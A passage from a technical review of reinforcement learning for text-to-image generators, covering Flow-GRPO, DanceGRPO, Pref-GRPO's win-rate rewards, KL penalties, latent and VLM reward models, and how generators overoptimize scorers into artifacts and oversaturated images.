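gradient for the weights = average of Σ_t score(x₀) × ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt),

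where x₀ is the finished image and p is the probability the generator gave to the latent it drew. The gradient symbol applies only to the generator's own probabilities. The scorer supplies a number and can be any program.

If the network predicts an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10 for one value in the latent, and the sampler draws 0.58, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the average is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.10² = 8. Training then moves the average up towards 0.58 if the finished image turned out better than other images, and down if it turned out worse. One draw gives very little information about which of the thousands of values mattered, so the method needs many images.

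Clark and colleagues compared the two approaches by training against the LAION aesthetic predictor, a differentiable scorer, on 45 simple prompts. DRaFT, which uses the scorer's gradient, was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which uses only the reward. Black supplied the DDPO results.

### Adding noise to flow models

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models. The network predicts a velocity, the direction that moves the latent from noise to image, and the sampler follows it without adding noise. Once the starting noise is fixed, each step has only one possible result, so there are no alternative results for training to make more or less likely.

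Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put the randomness back. Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), let v be the predicted velocity, and let ε be fresh Gaussian noise. Their step is

x_next = x_t + [v + (σ² / 2t) × (x_t + (1 − t)v)] × Δt + σ√|Δt| × ε,

where Δt is the negative change in t and σ sets the amount of fresh noise. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary flow step. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise the latent started from, so the middle term removes a bit more of the old noise to make room for the new. The latents at each noise level then have the same distribution as before, and the generator's images stay in character while individual steps become random.

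Liu and colleagues found that with too little added noise, the generator tried too few alternatives and learned slowly, while far too much noise degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero. They also generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

### The group-relative advantage

Flow-GRPO compares a group of images made for the same prompt, as the training of UnifiedReward-Think compared groups of written answers. An image with reward R gets the advantage A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

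If four images score 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.11, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of prompt difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, but scores of 0.68, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.65 would produce the same advantages.

Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over images and steps:

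min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL.

Here ρ is the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability when the image was made, and ε is now a small constant, not noise. If ε is 0.2, making a good step more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective any further. This keeps one batch of images from changing the generator too much.

All the steps that produced an image get the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. A good early step is therefore penalized for a bad late one. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is one attempt to credit each step separately.

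Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's checks as the reward, which raised its GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%. Some of that gain could come from learning what GenEval's object detector accepts. But the generator's spatial-relations score on a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, also rose from 0.285 to 0.545. After training on groups of two to four objects, it drew groups of five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

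### What the KL penalty does

The last term, β × KL, is the usual penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so the penalty has a simple form:

KL = ‖new average − original average‖² / (2σ²|Δt|).

It is small if the two generators would move the latent to nearly the same place.

In the GenEval experiment, the generator reached 95% with or without the penalty. Without it, DeQA, an automatic image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, while with it the score was 4.01. When PickScore was the reward, dropping the penalty left the quality scores about the same, but the generator produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents reward hacking and does more than stopping early would, but makes training longer.

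Other teams disagree. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty made so little difference that it was left out by default. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the penalty only slows training, since runs with and without it produced images with similar faults once they reached similar rewards. The teams used different generators, rewards and penalty strengths, so the penalty may help in some settings and only slow training in others.

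### DanceGRPO and DiffusionNFT

DanceGRPO appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO and applies nearly the same method to older diffusion models as well as flow models, and to video as well as images. Unlike Flow-GRPO, it starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable. It can also combine several scorers by adding up the advantages from each instead of the raw scores, which are on different scales.

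Training FLUX against HPSv2.1 alone raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. With the plain CLIP score added as a second reward, the HPSv2.1 score was 0.343 and the GenEval score was 0.687. CLIP measures relations and counts poorly, but here it was good enough to keep the images faithful to their prompts.

DiffusionNFT, which Su and colleagues used in their experiments, needs only finished images and their scores, without step probabilities. The developer can therefore generate the images with an ordinary deterministic sampler and does not have to store the intermediate steps. The method adds noise to the finished images and has the network predict the velocity, as in the generator's original training. Training moves the prediction towards the velocity that leads to a high-scoring image and away from the one that leads to a low-scoring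 image.

### Did VLM scorers force the change?

Research on GRPO for generators has grown rapidly since mid-2025, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), which covers work on images, video, speech and 3D objects. VLM reward models spread at about the same time. One simple explanation is that developers stopped using reward gradients because VLMs do not provide them.

The explanation is right about judges that write out a verdict. If a model rates an image 7 out of 10, a tiny change to the pixels almost always leaves the rating at 7, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Black and colleagues ran into this in 2023 with a reward that measured how well the VLM LLaVA's description of the generated image matched the prompt. Pref-GRPO also has no gradient to use, because it relies on written comparisons from UnifiedReward-Think.

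A score head's output and an answer probability both change smoothly with the image, so gradients can pass through them to the generator. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by ReFL with gradients through HPSv3, which has a score head. The *RewardDance* team at ByteDance used ReFL with the probability of "yes" from VLMs of up to 26 billion parameters. Several members of that team had worked on DanceGRPO, which had criticised ReFL a few months earlier.

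The rewards in the early policy-gradient papers do not fit the explanation either. For images, DanceGRPO used HPSv2.1 and CLIP, both differentiable. Flow-GRPO used PickScore, also differentiable, and two rule-based checks, one for the objects in GenEval prompts and one for the spelling of text in the image. Only the rule-based checks required a method that works without reward gradients. For video, DanceGRPO did use a VLM reward model, VideoAlign, but its score is differentiable, and Xue and colleagues objected to ReFL there because of the memory it needs.

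Training with gradients was not clearly worse than training with rewards alone where both were possible. In Xue and colleagues' own comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the HPSv2.1 score was 0.365 for DanceGRPO, 0.357 for ReFL (which uses gradients) and 0.297 for DDPO. With the CLIP score as the reward, the results were 0.421, 0.418 and 0.381. GRPO had closed most of the gap that made DDPO look wasteful, and it accepts any reward. These advantages, together with the memory that gradients require, seem to explain the shift to rewards alone better than the adoption of VLM scorers does. A VLM's size does still make training with gradients harder, since a 7-billion-parameter scorer has to keep its intermediate values for the backward pass.

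When a reward has no gradient, developers can sometimes train a small network to approximate the reward and use that network's gradient instead, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes. The approximation is reliable only on images like those the small network was trained on, and the generator soon produces different images as its own training proceeds.

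### Scoring the latent itself

In reward backpropagation with CLIP or a VLM, the generator works on latents and the scorer on pixels, so every update has to run the decoder and backpropagate through it. Liu and colleagues propose avoiding this with DiNa-LRM, a scorer that reads latents directly. It is built from the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with about 2 billion parameters, and a small head reads features from several layers and returns one number. *DiT-Reward* also turns a generator into a scorer, but DiNa-LRM is designed to reduce the computation needed for training.

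The generator's network learned from noisy latents, and it works poorly as a scorer when the latents are clean. DiNa-LRM therefore adds the same noise to both images of a preference pair and learns to predict the human choice from the noisy versions. Noise hides detail, so the model should be less sure of its answer when there is more of it. With t as the noise level and Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that people prefer the first image is

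P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(2s²) ), where s² = 2t² + 0.01.

If the scores differ by 0.5, P is above 0.999 with no noise, 0.73 at a noise level of 0.4, and 0.62 at 0.8. The model can thus learn from very noisy latents without being penalised heavily when the evidence for the right answer is gone. Replacing this rule with a fixed uncertainty lowered accuracy on HPSv2's test pairs from 82.1% to 78.7%.

The team trained DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3. The table gives preference accuracy in their tests. LRM-SDXL is an earlier latent reward model. The last row gives the accuracy when features from three noise levels are combined.

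| Scorer | Type | ImageReward's pairs | HPSv2's pairs | HPDv3 | GenAI Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-based | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| MPS | CLIP-based | 66.4% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| HPSv3 | VLM reward model | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% |
| LRM-SDXL | Latent | 60.4% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| DiNa-LRM | Latent | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.4% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Latent | 61.8% | 84.3% | 74.9% | 69.0% |

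DiNa-LRM is far better than the earlier latent model. It averages 71.5% over the four tests, or 72.5% with three noise levels, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3 and 70.5% for MPS, the best CLIP-based scorer. Its lead over MPS comes entirely from HPDv3, the dataset it was trained on. Over the other three tests, MPS averages 72.6% and DiNa-LRM 70.3%, or 71.7% with three noise levels. The case for DiNa-LRM therefore rests more on its lower compute requirements than on its accuracy.

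For one ReFL update on a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, DiNa-LRM needed 51.4% less peak memory than HPSv3, a VLM three or four times its size. Computing the reward took 71.1% fewer arithmetic operations, and the backward pass and update took 46.4% fewer. Liu and colleagues did not report running times, but in a run of 150 updates, the generator's PickScore, which was not used in training, rose faster with DiNa-LRM than with HPSv3. A CLIP-based scorer also needs much less memory than HPSv3, and it is unclear how much DiNa-LRM would save compared with one.

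A latent scorer only works for generators that share its latent space. One trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium could be used to train the Large version, which has a compatible latent space, but a generator with a different decoder would need a new scorer. Larger networks did not make better scorers in these tests. The FLUX version of DiNa-LRM, with 12 billion parameters, averaged 69.9%. Liu and colleagues also warn that pixel-level faults, which training can amplify, may be hard to detect in the latent.

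### A critic for every step

Liang and colleagues keep the policy-gradient approach but replace the group comparison with a critic, a copy of the generator trained to predict the final reward from a half-finished latent. If the prediction rises after a step, that step gets the credit. This addresses GRPO's weakness of assigning a single advantage to the whole chain, and the method needs only one image per prompt.

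Earlier critics worked on pixels, which required decoding a blurry estimate of the image at every step. Computing the values took 28 to 35 seconds with critics built on HPSv2.1, CLIP and BLIP, compared with 10 seconds for the latent critic. Training took 52 to 86 seconds for the pixel critics and 20 seconds for the latent critic. Because the decoder runs dozens of times for each image, CLIP's small size saves little time.

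With GenEval as the only reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 97.6% on GenEval when trained with the critic and 96.2% with GRPO. With CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval as equal rewards, training with the critic gave a much higher GenEval score than GRPO (92.4% against 77.1%) but a lower HPSv2.1 score (0.313 against 0.339).

The critic also provides gradients for non-differentiable rewards, such as GenEval's checks, because it is differentiable and predicts their results. During generation, the sampler can use the critic's gradient to push each unfinished latent towards a higher predicted reward, without changing the generator's weights any further.

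## Scoring images one at a time or in pairs

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the reward hacking in image generators to the division by the group's standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula. Their method, Pref-GRPO, compares images in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

### How a tiny gap becomes a large advantage

Pointwise scorers often give nearly the same score to similar images. Suppose four images for one prompt get 3.30, 3.31, 3.32 and 3.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.011, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages. The generator therefore learns as much from a gap of 0.03, which may be noise, as from a gap of 3.

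Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". They show that, without clipping or the KL penalty, the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. So a lead of 0.01 counts 100 times as much in a group with σ = 0.01 as in one with σ = 1.

As evidence, they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev by Flow-GRPO with UnifiedReward's ratings as the reward. The ratings kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2 as the reward, the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160, earlier than with UnifiedReward. HPSv2's scores within a group were also closer together than UnifiedReward's, as expected from the argument, though the two scorers differ in many other ways.

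The argument explains why the generator moved so fast, but not why it moved towards dark images. UnifiedReward must have rated darker images slightly higher, and the division only enlarged that bias. Wang and colleagues make a similar point against shrinking or clipping the advantages as a remedy, which would slow the drift without changing its direction.

### Win rates

Pref-GRPO changes only the reward:

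1. The generator makes eight images for one prompt, all from the same starting noise.
2. UnifiedReward-Think compares every image with every other.
3. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
4. GRPO converts the win rates into advantages in the usual way, including the division by the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives the group a larger standard deviation and keeps small gaps from being magnified. But step 4 cancels the wider spread. If four images have a strict ranking, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before.

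A strict ranking of eight images always gives advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, no matter how much the images differ. A comparer that picked winners at random would still produce a training signal, because 28 wins cannot be divided equally among eight images. Any benefit of Pref-GRPO must therefore come from something other than the wider spread.

One possibility is uneven gaps between scores. In this example, one image scores well above the rest:

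| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.30 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 3.50 |
| Advantage from scores | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.45 | 1.73 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Win rates limit how much credit a single image can get. In a group of eight, an outlier can reach an advantage of 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with win rates. This helps if the outlier exploits a flaw in the scorer. But image 3 now has a positive advantage for beating image 2 by 0.01, so in this case win rates enlarge the trivial gaps more than scores do.

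The two methods also handle ties differently. If a scorer gives all four images 3.3, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them. UnifiedReward-Think never outputs a tie, so it still ranks the images, which helps only if it can detect real differences between them.

The last possibility is that UnifiedReward-Think is simply a better judge than UnifiedReward.

### Results and the ablation

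Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with each reward. To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of using the better judge, they also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, counting the image with the higher score as the winner of each comparison. The conversion added no new judgments to the reward.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
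|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Training with Pref-GRPO gave a UniGenBench score 5.84 points higher than training on UnifiedReward's scores. The gain was 12.69 points on written text and 12.04 on logical reasoning, but only 0.84 on grammar. The training prompts came from the same automatic pipeline as UniGenBench's test prompts, which probably increased the gain. The lead was smaller on benchmarks from other teams, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench. The evidence on image quality consists of automatic scores and sample images, with no human votes.

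Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates accounted for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval. The rest came from replacing UnifiedReward's ratings with UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons. That change introduced reasoning and direct comparison of images together, and their effects can't be separated because the experiment didn't include a control in which UnifiedReward-Think rates each image alone.

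Wang and colleagues still conclude that switching to relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, because the win rates from UnifiedReward's scores greatly reduced the dark drift. This result is separate from the benchmark gains and is based on how the images looked. The method still divided by the standard deviation, so the reduction most likely came from limiting outliers.

Pref-GRPO tolerated some errors in the comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reversed the results of a random 10%, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised the UniGenBench score to 70.02 and the GenEval score to 71.26, but lowered PickScore to 22.86 and the aesthetic score to 6.44.

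### A reward with a fixed average

When the reward is a score, a developer can plot its average during training and compare it with the images. This doesn't work with win rates, because the average win rate in a group is always one half. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) analyses rewards of this kind for language models, using the version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. It describes training as a zero-sum tournament in which each answer gains by beating the others in its group.

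For a pure win rate, they show that GRPO's baseline multiplies the signal by K/(K − 1) for a group of K images, or 8/7 for eight, which changes only the size of the step. The greater difficulty is that training on such a reward may not maximize any objective. If a comparer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the generator can cycle through them indefinitely. Even with consistent preferences, the generator moves towards the images that win, including any that win because of the comparer's bias.

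### Evidence from other experiments

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for the UnifiedReward-Flex paper, using nine images per prompt and a different automatic evaluator. FLUX.1-dev scored 59.39 on UniGenBench before training, 60.87 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 68.89 after training on UnifiedReward-Think's win rates. Training on HPSv2, HPSv3 or PickScore slightly lowered its score. UnifiedReward-Think's win rates thus produced a gain under both evaluators, though UnifiedReward's developers ran both experiments.

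The same paper shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. Replacing UnifiedReward-Think with UnifiedReward-Flex raised the score to 71.13 when the reward was the overall win rate. Mixing in separate win rates for its three fixed headings raised it to 73.95. Training the video generator Wan2.1 with VideoAlign's scores cut a measure of motion in its videos from 58.6 to 41.6. Training with UnifiedReward-Think's win rates left the measure at 58.3, and training with UnifiedReward-Flex's raised it to 70.8.

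Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently tested joint judging in *Qwen-Image-PE*. They trained a language model to expand short requests into detailed prompts and left the image generator unchanged. A VLM judged the resulting images on lighting, composition, layout and detail, using the same criteria whether it saw one image at a time or the whole group in a single grid. Its order matched human preferences on 50.9% of pairs when it judged images alone, about the same as guessing, and on 59.1% when it judged them together.

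The benefit in training was smaller. The benchmark score went from 61.52 to 62.17 with joint judging and to 61.36 with separate judging, and joint judging was worse on realism. This experiment supports the claim that a judge detects more when the candidates are side by side. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generated driving scenes, also found an advantage for pairwise scoring. It compared two scorers built on the same frozen image encoder, and the pairwise model picked the better picture of a vehicle 95% of the time, against 91% for the pointwise model.

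In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one VLM on human ratings from 1 to 5 and another on human preference pairs, then used each as the reward to train an image generator. In the samples they show, the generator trained with the rating-based scorer made cleaner images with finer detail. They attribute this to ratings recording how good an image is, while a preference records only which of two is better.

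However, both of their scorers rated images one at a time, so the experiment compares labels for training a scorer, while Pref-GRPO concerns how a scorer is applied. The annotators also followed different instructions for the two datasets, which weakens the comparison. VideoAlign's developers had found that preferences made better training labels for video.

### Changing the division instead

If dividing by a small standard deviation causes the problem, a developer could change the divisor and keep pointwise scores. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) does this for video. It subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.25, scores of 3.30, 3.31, 3.32 and 3.33 get advantages of only −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. Groups with large score differences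 still get large advantages.

The strongest evidence for the amplification argument comes from language models. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text game, with an added reward for accurate predictions. Their success rate collapsed to 0%. When the agents trained without the division, they succeeded 51.6% of the time, close to the 49.5% for agents that never had the added reward. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse. Every attempt in such a group gets the same task reward, so the division can enlarge small differences in the added reward.

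Removing normalization altogether can be just as harmful. In *GenRM-Flow* (2026), a video generator trained on raw rewards collapsed within about 250 steps, while training with the usual normalization was stable. Raw rewards differ widely between prompts, and this version did not subtract the group mean, which would have removed those differences. Training for the text-game agents still subtracted the mean and omitted only the division, so the two results are compatible.

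Other researchers confirm that scores cluster, but they respond differently. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found tight clusters in groups of 24 images scored with PickScore, and trained only on 12 images from the top and bottom of each group. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) warns that training stalls when the scores in a group vary too little. Identical scores stall training, but scores that are merely close give advantages as large as widely spread scores do. Xu and colleagues avoid many groups with close scores by testing prompts before training and discarding those for which the generator's images all score about the same.

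Clustered scores may not always be the main cause of reward hacking. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) traces it to the probability ratio that GRPO clips to keep each update small. The ratio should stay centred on 1, but in diffusion models it often shifts, and the clipping then fails for images with positive advantages. Xu and colleagues found that training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. They slowed it by training on a selected subset, mostly the noisy early steps. Neither explanation depends on whether the scorer judges images alone or in pairs.

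### The number of comparisons

A pointwise scorer needs G judgments for a group of G images, and comparing every pair needs G(G − 1)/2. Eight images need 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and 24 images need 24 scores or 276 comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured the time that pairwise comparison adds in Pref-GRPO, with four groups per training step and the reward model running on four H800 GPUs.

| Images per group | Scores per step | Time for scores | Comparisons per step | Time for comparisons |
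|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | | | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Time grew more slowly than the number of comparisons because the server handles many requests in parallel. These counts include only one comparison per pair. Judging each pair in both orders, the usual check for order bias, would double them.

Order bias matters more in training than in a benchmark, because a reversed verdict becomes a reversed reward. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) swapped the order of image pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its preferred image on about 25% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B on 44.1% and Qwen3.5-9B on 54.7%. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (51.3% and 51.5%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

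Some methods need fewer calls to the judge than comparing every pair. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which was tested on long written answers, runs a knockout among small groups. It used 21 calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs, cut the running time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, and gave a better final score. Zhang and colleagues' grid needs one call for each criterion and each shuffled arrangement of the images, regardless of how many images are in the group. They did not test all-pairs judging because they considered it impractical at their scale.

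Bai and colleagues use pairs only to train the scorer. Their model writes a checklist for each image and rates the image alone. In training, it receives a reward when its rating of the preferred image exceeds its average rating of the other by a set margin, and a larger gap earns no extra reward. The researchers first tried a Bradley-Terry reward, but it kept growing with the gap and pushed the ratings towards the two ends of the scale. When rating images separately, the base model gave both images the same rating in 40.9% of GenAI Arena pairs, and the trained model did so in 12.2%.

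Su and colleagues point out that a separate score, unlike a win rate, can also filter a collection by a fixed threshold and rate an image that has nothing to be compared with. A win rate of 1 shows only that an image was the best of its group, and the whole group may be poor.

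## What happens when a generator is trained hard against a scorer

Any scorer that sometimes prefers the worse of two images leaves room for overoptimization. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, start from the generator that training with a KL penalty would produce if it ran all the way to its optimum:

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator produces image x, r(x) is the image's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original generator is equally likely to produce two images, and people prefer the first, but the scorer rates the second 0.2 higher. With β at 0.05, the trained generator produces the worse image e^(0.2/0.05) ≈ 55 times as often as the better one. With β at 0.2, the ratio falls to 2.7, but the stronger penalty also reduces the improvement on every pair that the scorer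 ranks correctly.

The formula applies to both CLIP-based scorers and VLMs. A VLM reward model helps only if it makes fewer or smaller mistakes on the images the generator comes to produce during training.

Human votes confirm that training a generator against a CLIP-based scorer can raise its score while making its images worse. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore with Flow-GRPO, which raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82. Twelve expert evaluators nevertheless found the image quality worse than the original generator's. Developers can stop training before the images collapse, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this does not remove the cause.

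The evidence on VLM scorers is more mixed. Training FLUX.1-dev against UnifiedReward pushed it towards dark images, and a generator trained with HPSv3 ignored instructions about style. RewardDance, however, argues that a large enough VLM mostly avoids the problem.

### Four rewards and their side effects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the failures that different scorers cause. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards: HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

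| Reward | Scores that improved | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor | Object and prompt-match checks | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Its own | HPSv2, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately | Fewer clear losses | Still oversaturated |

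The HPSv2 run was the least stable, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. ORM did not cause the garish colours, but it lowered appearance scores much as the object detector did. So the drift depended more on what the scorer measured than on whether it was a VLM.

Under all four rewards, the generator also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Combining rewards did not remove them. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports similar artifacts with a reward that added a VLM's yes-or-no judgment of prompt match to PickScore. During Flow-GRPO training, grid-like patterns appeared in the images, faded, and came back, which suggests that the combined reward penalised them only weakly.

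Training a generator on a narrow reward can produce some real improvements. Bhatnagar had people check images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after it was trained with GenEval's detector as the reward. For prompts that specified a position, a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time, while people found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time.

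### Can scorers detect the artifacts?

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible artifacts and the other did not. A scorer got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Type | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP-based | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
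| DeQA | VLM | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-based | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ORM | VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ImageReward | BLIP-based | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | Prompted VLM | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would typically be within about 3.5 points of 50% accuracy, so HPSv2 and DeQA were no better than guessing. The older ImageReward slightly beat UnifiedReward, but UnifiedReward was right more often when it gave the two images different scores. Its main weakness was the 92 ties, which don't train a generator to avoid artifacts.

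ArtifactReward is the team's remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.75. The VLM itself is not retrained. Instead, a language model starts from a one-line question, examines the mistakes the current question causes, writes improved versions, and keeps those that best separate clean from damaged images. One resulting question tells the VLM to look for lighting, object placement and blending errors and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The tuning used only about 200 labelled images. If the 202 test pairs included any of them, the 0.80 is too high.

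The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images. The table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings, from 0 to 1, for Janus-Pro-1B and the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
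| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Training made the small generator more realistic under every reward, despite the artifacts. The larger one started from better images, and HPSv2 and Grounding DINO made it worse. A weak generator can apparently gain from a scorer that harms a stronger one, which may be why some of these scorers seemed adequate in earlier years. ArtifactReward helped in every case, though it lowered the aesthetic ratings of the generators trained with HPSv2, probably because their colours became less vivid. GPT-4o and the VLM behind ArtifactReward may overlook the same faults, so these gains need a human check.

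### The case for larger scorers

*RewardDance* makes the strongest claim for VLM scorers. It argues that the score head kept earlier VLM reward models from improving with size. Its own reward is the probability that the VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the generated image is better than a reference image. The instruction lists what to compare, such as objects, written text, style and setting. A stronger VLM wrote reasons for the training examples.

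The reference images come from the generator itself:

1. Before reward training starts, the generator makes up to 16 images for each prompt.
2. The reward model compares them in pairs and ranks them by their wins.
3. The best images become the references, and the generator's new images earn a high reward only by beating them.

The team then trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each one to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, by passing gradients through the "yes" probability. People scored the generators' images out of 100 on whether they showed the elements requested in 240 prompts. The middle columns give preference accuracy on held-out pairs from the reward model's own data and on pairs from other datasets, including ImageReward's.

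| Reward model | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, other datasets | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The increase from 74.1 to 84.8 is large and based on human judgment, which makes it better evidence than most results in this field. A generator with about a fifth of Seedream 3.0's parameters gained less (65.5 to 67.3) when the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters. The team concludes that large generators need large reward models. It also suggests that a reward model's accuracy on other datasets predicts the result of training a generator better than its accuracy on its own data. The 4-billion-parameter reward model supports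 this on Seedream 3.0, where it beat the 2-billion one despite being less accurate on its own data, but not on FLUX.1-dev.

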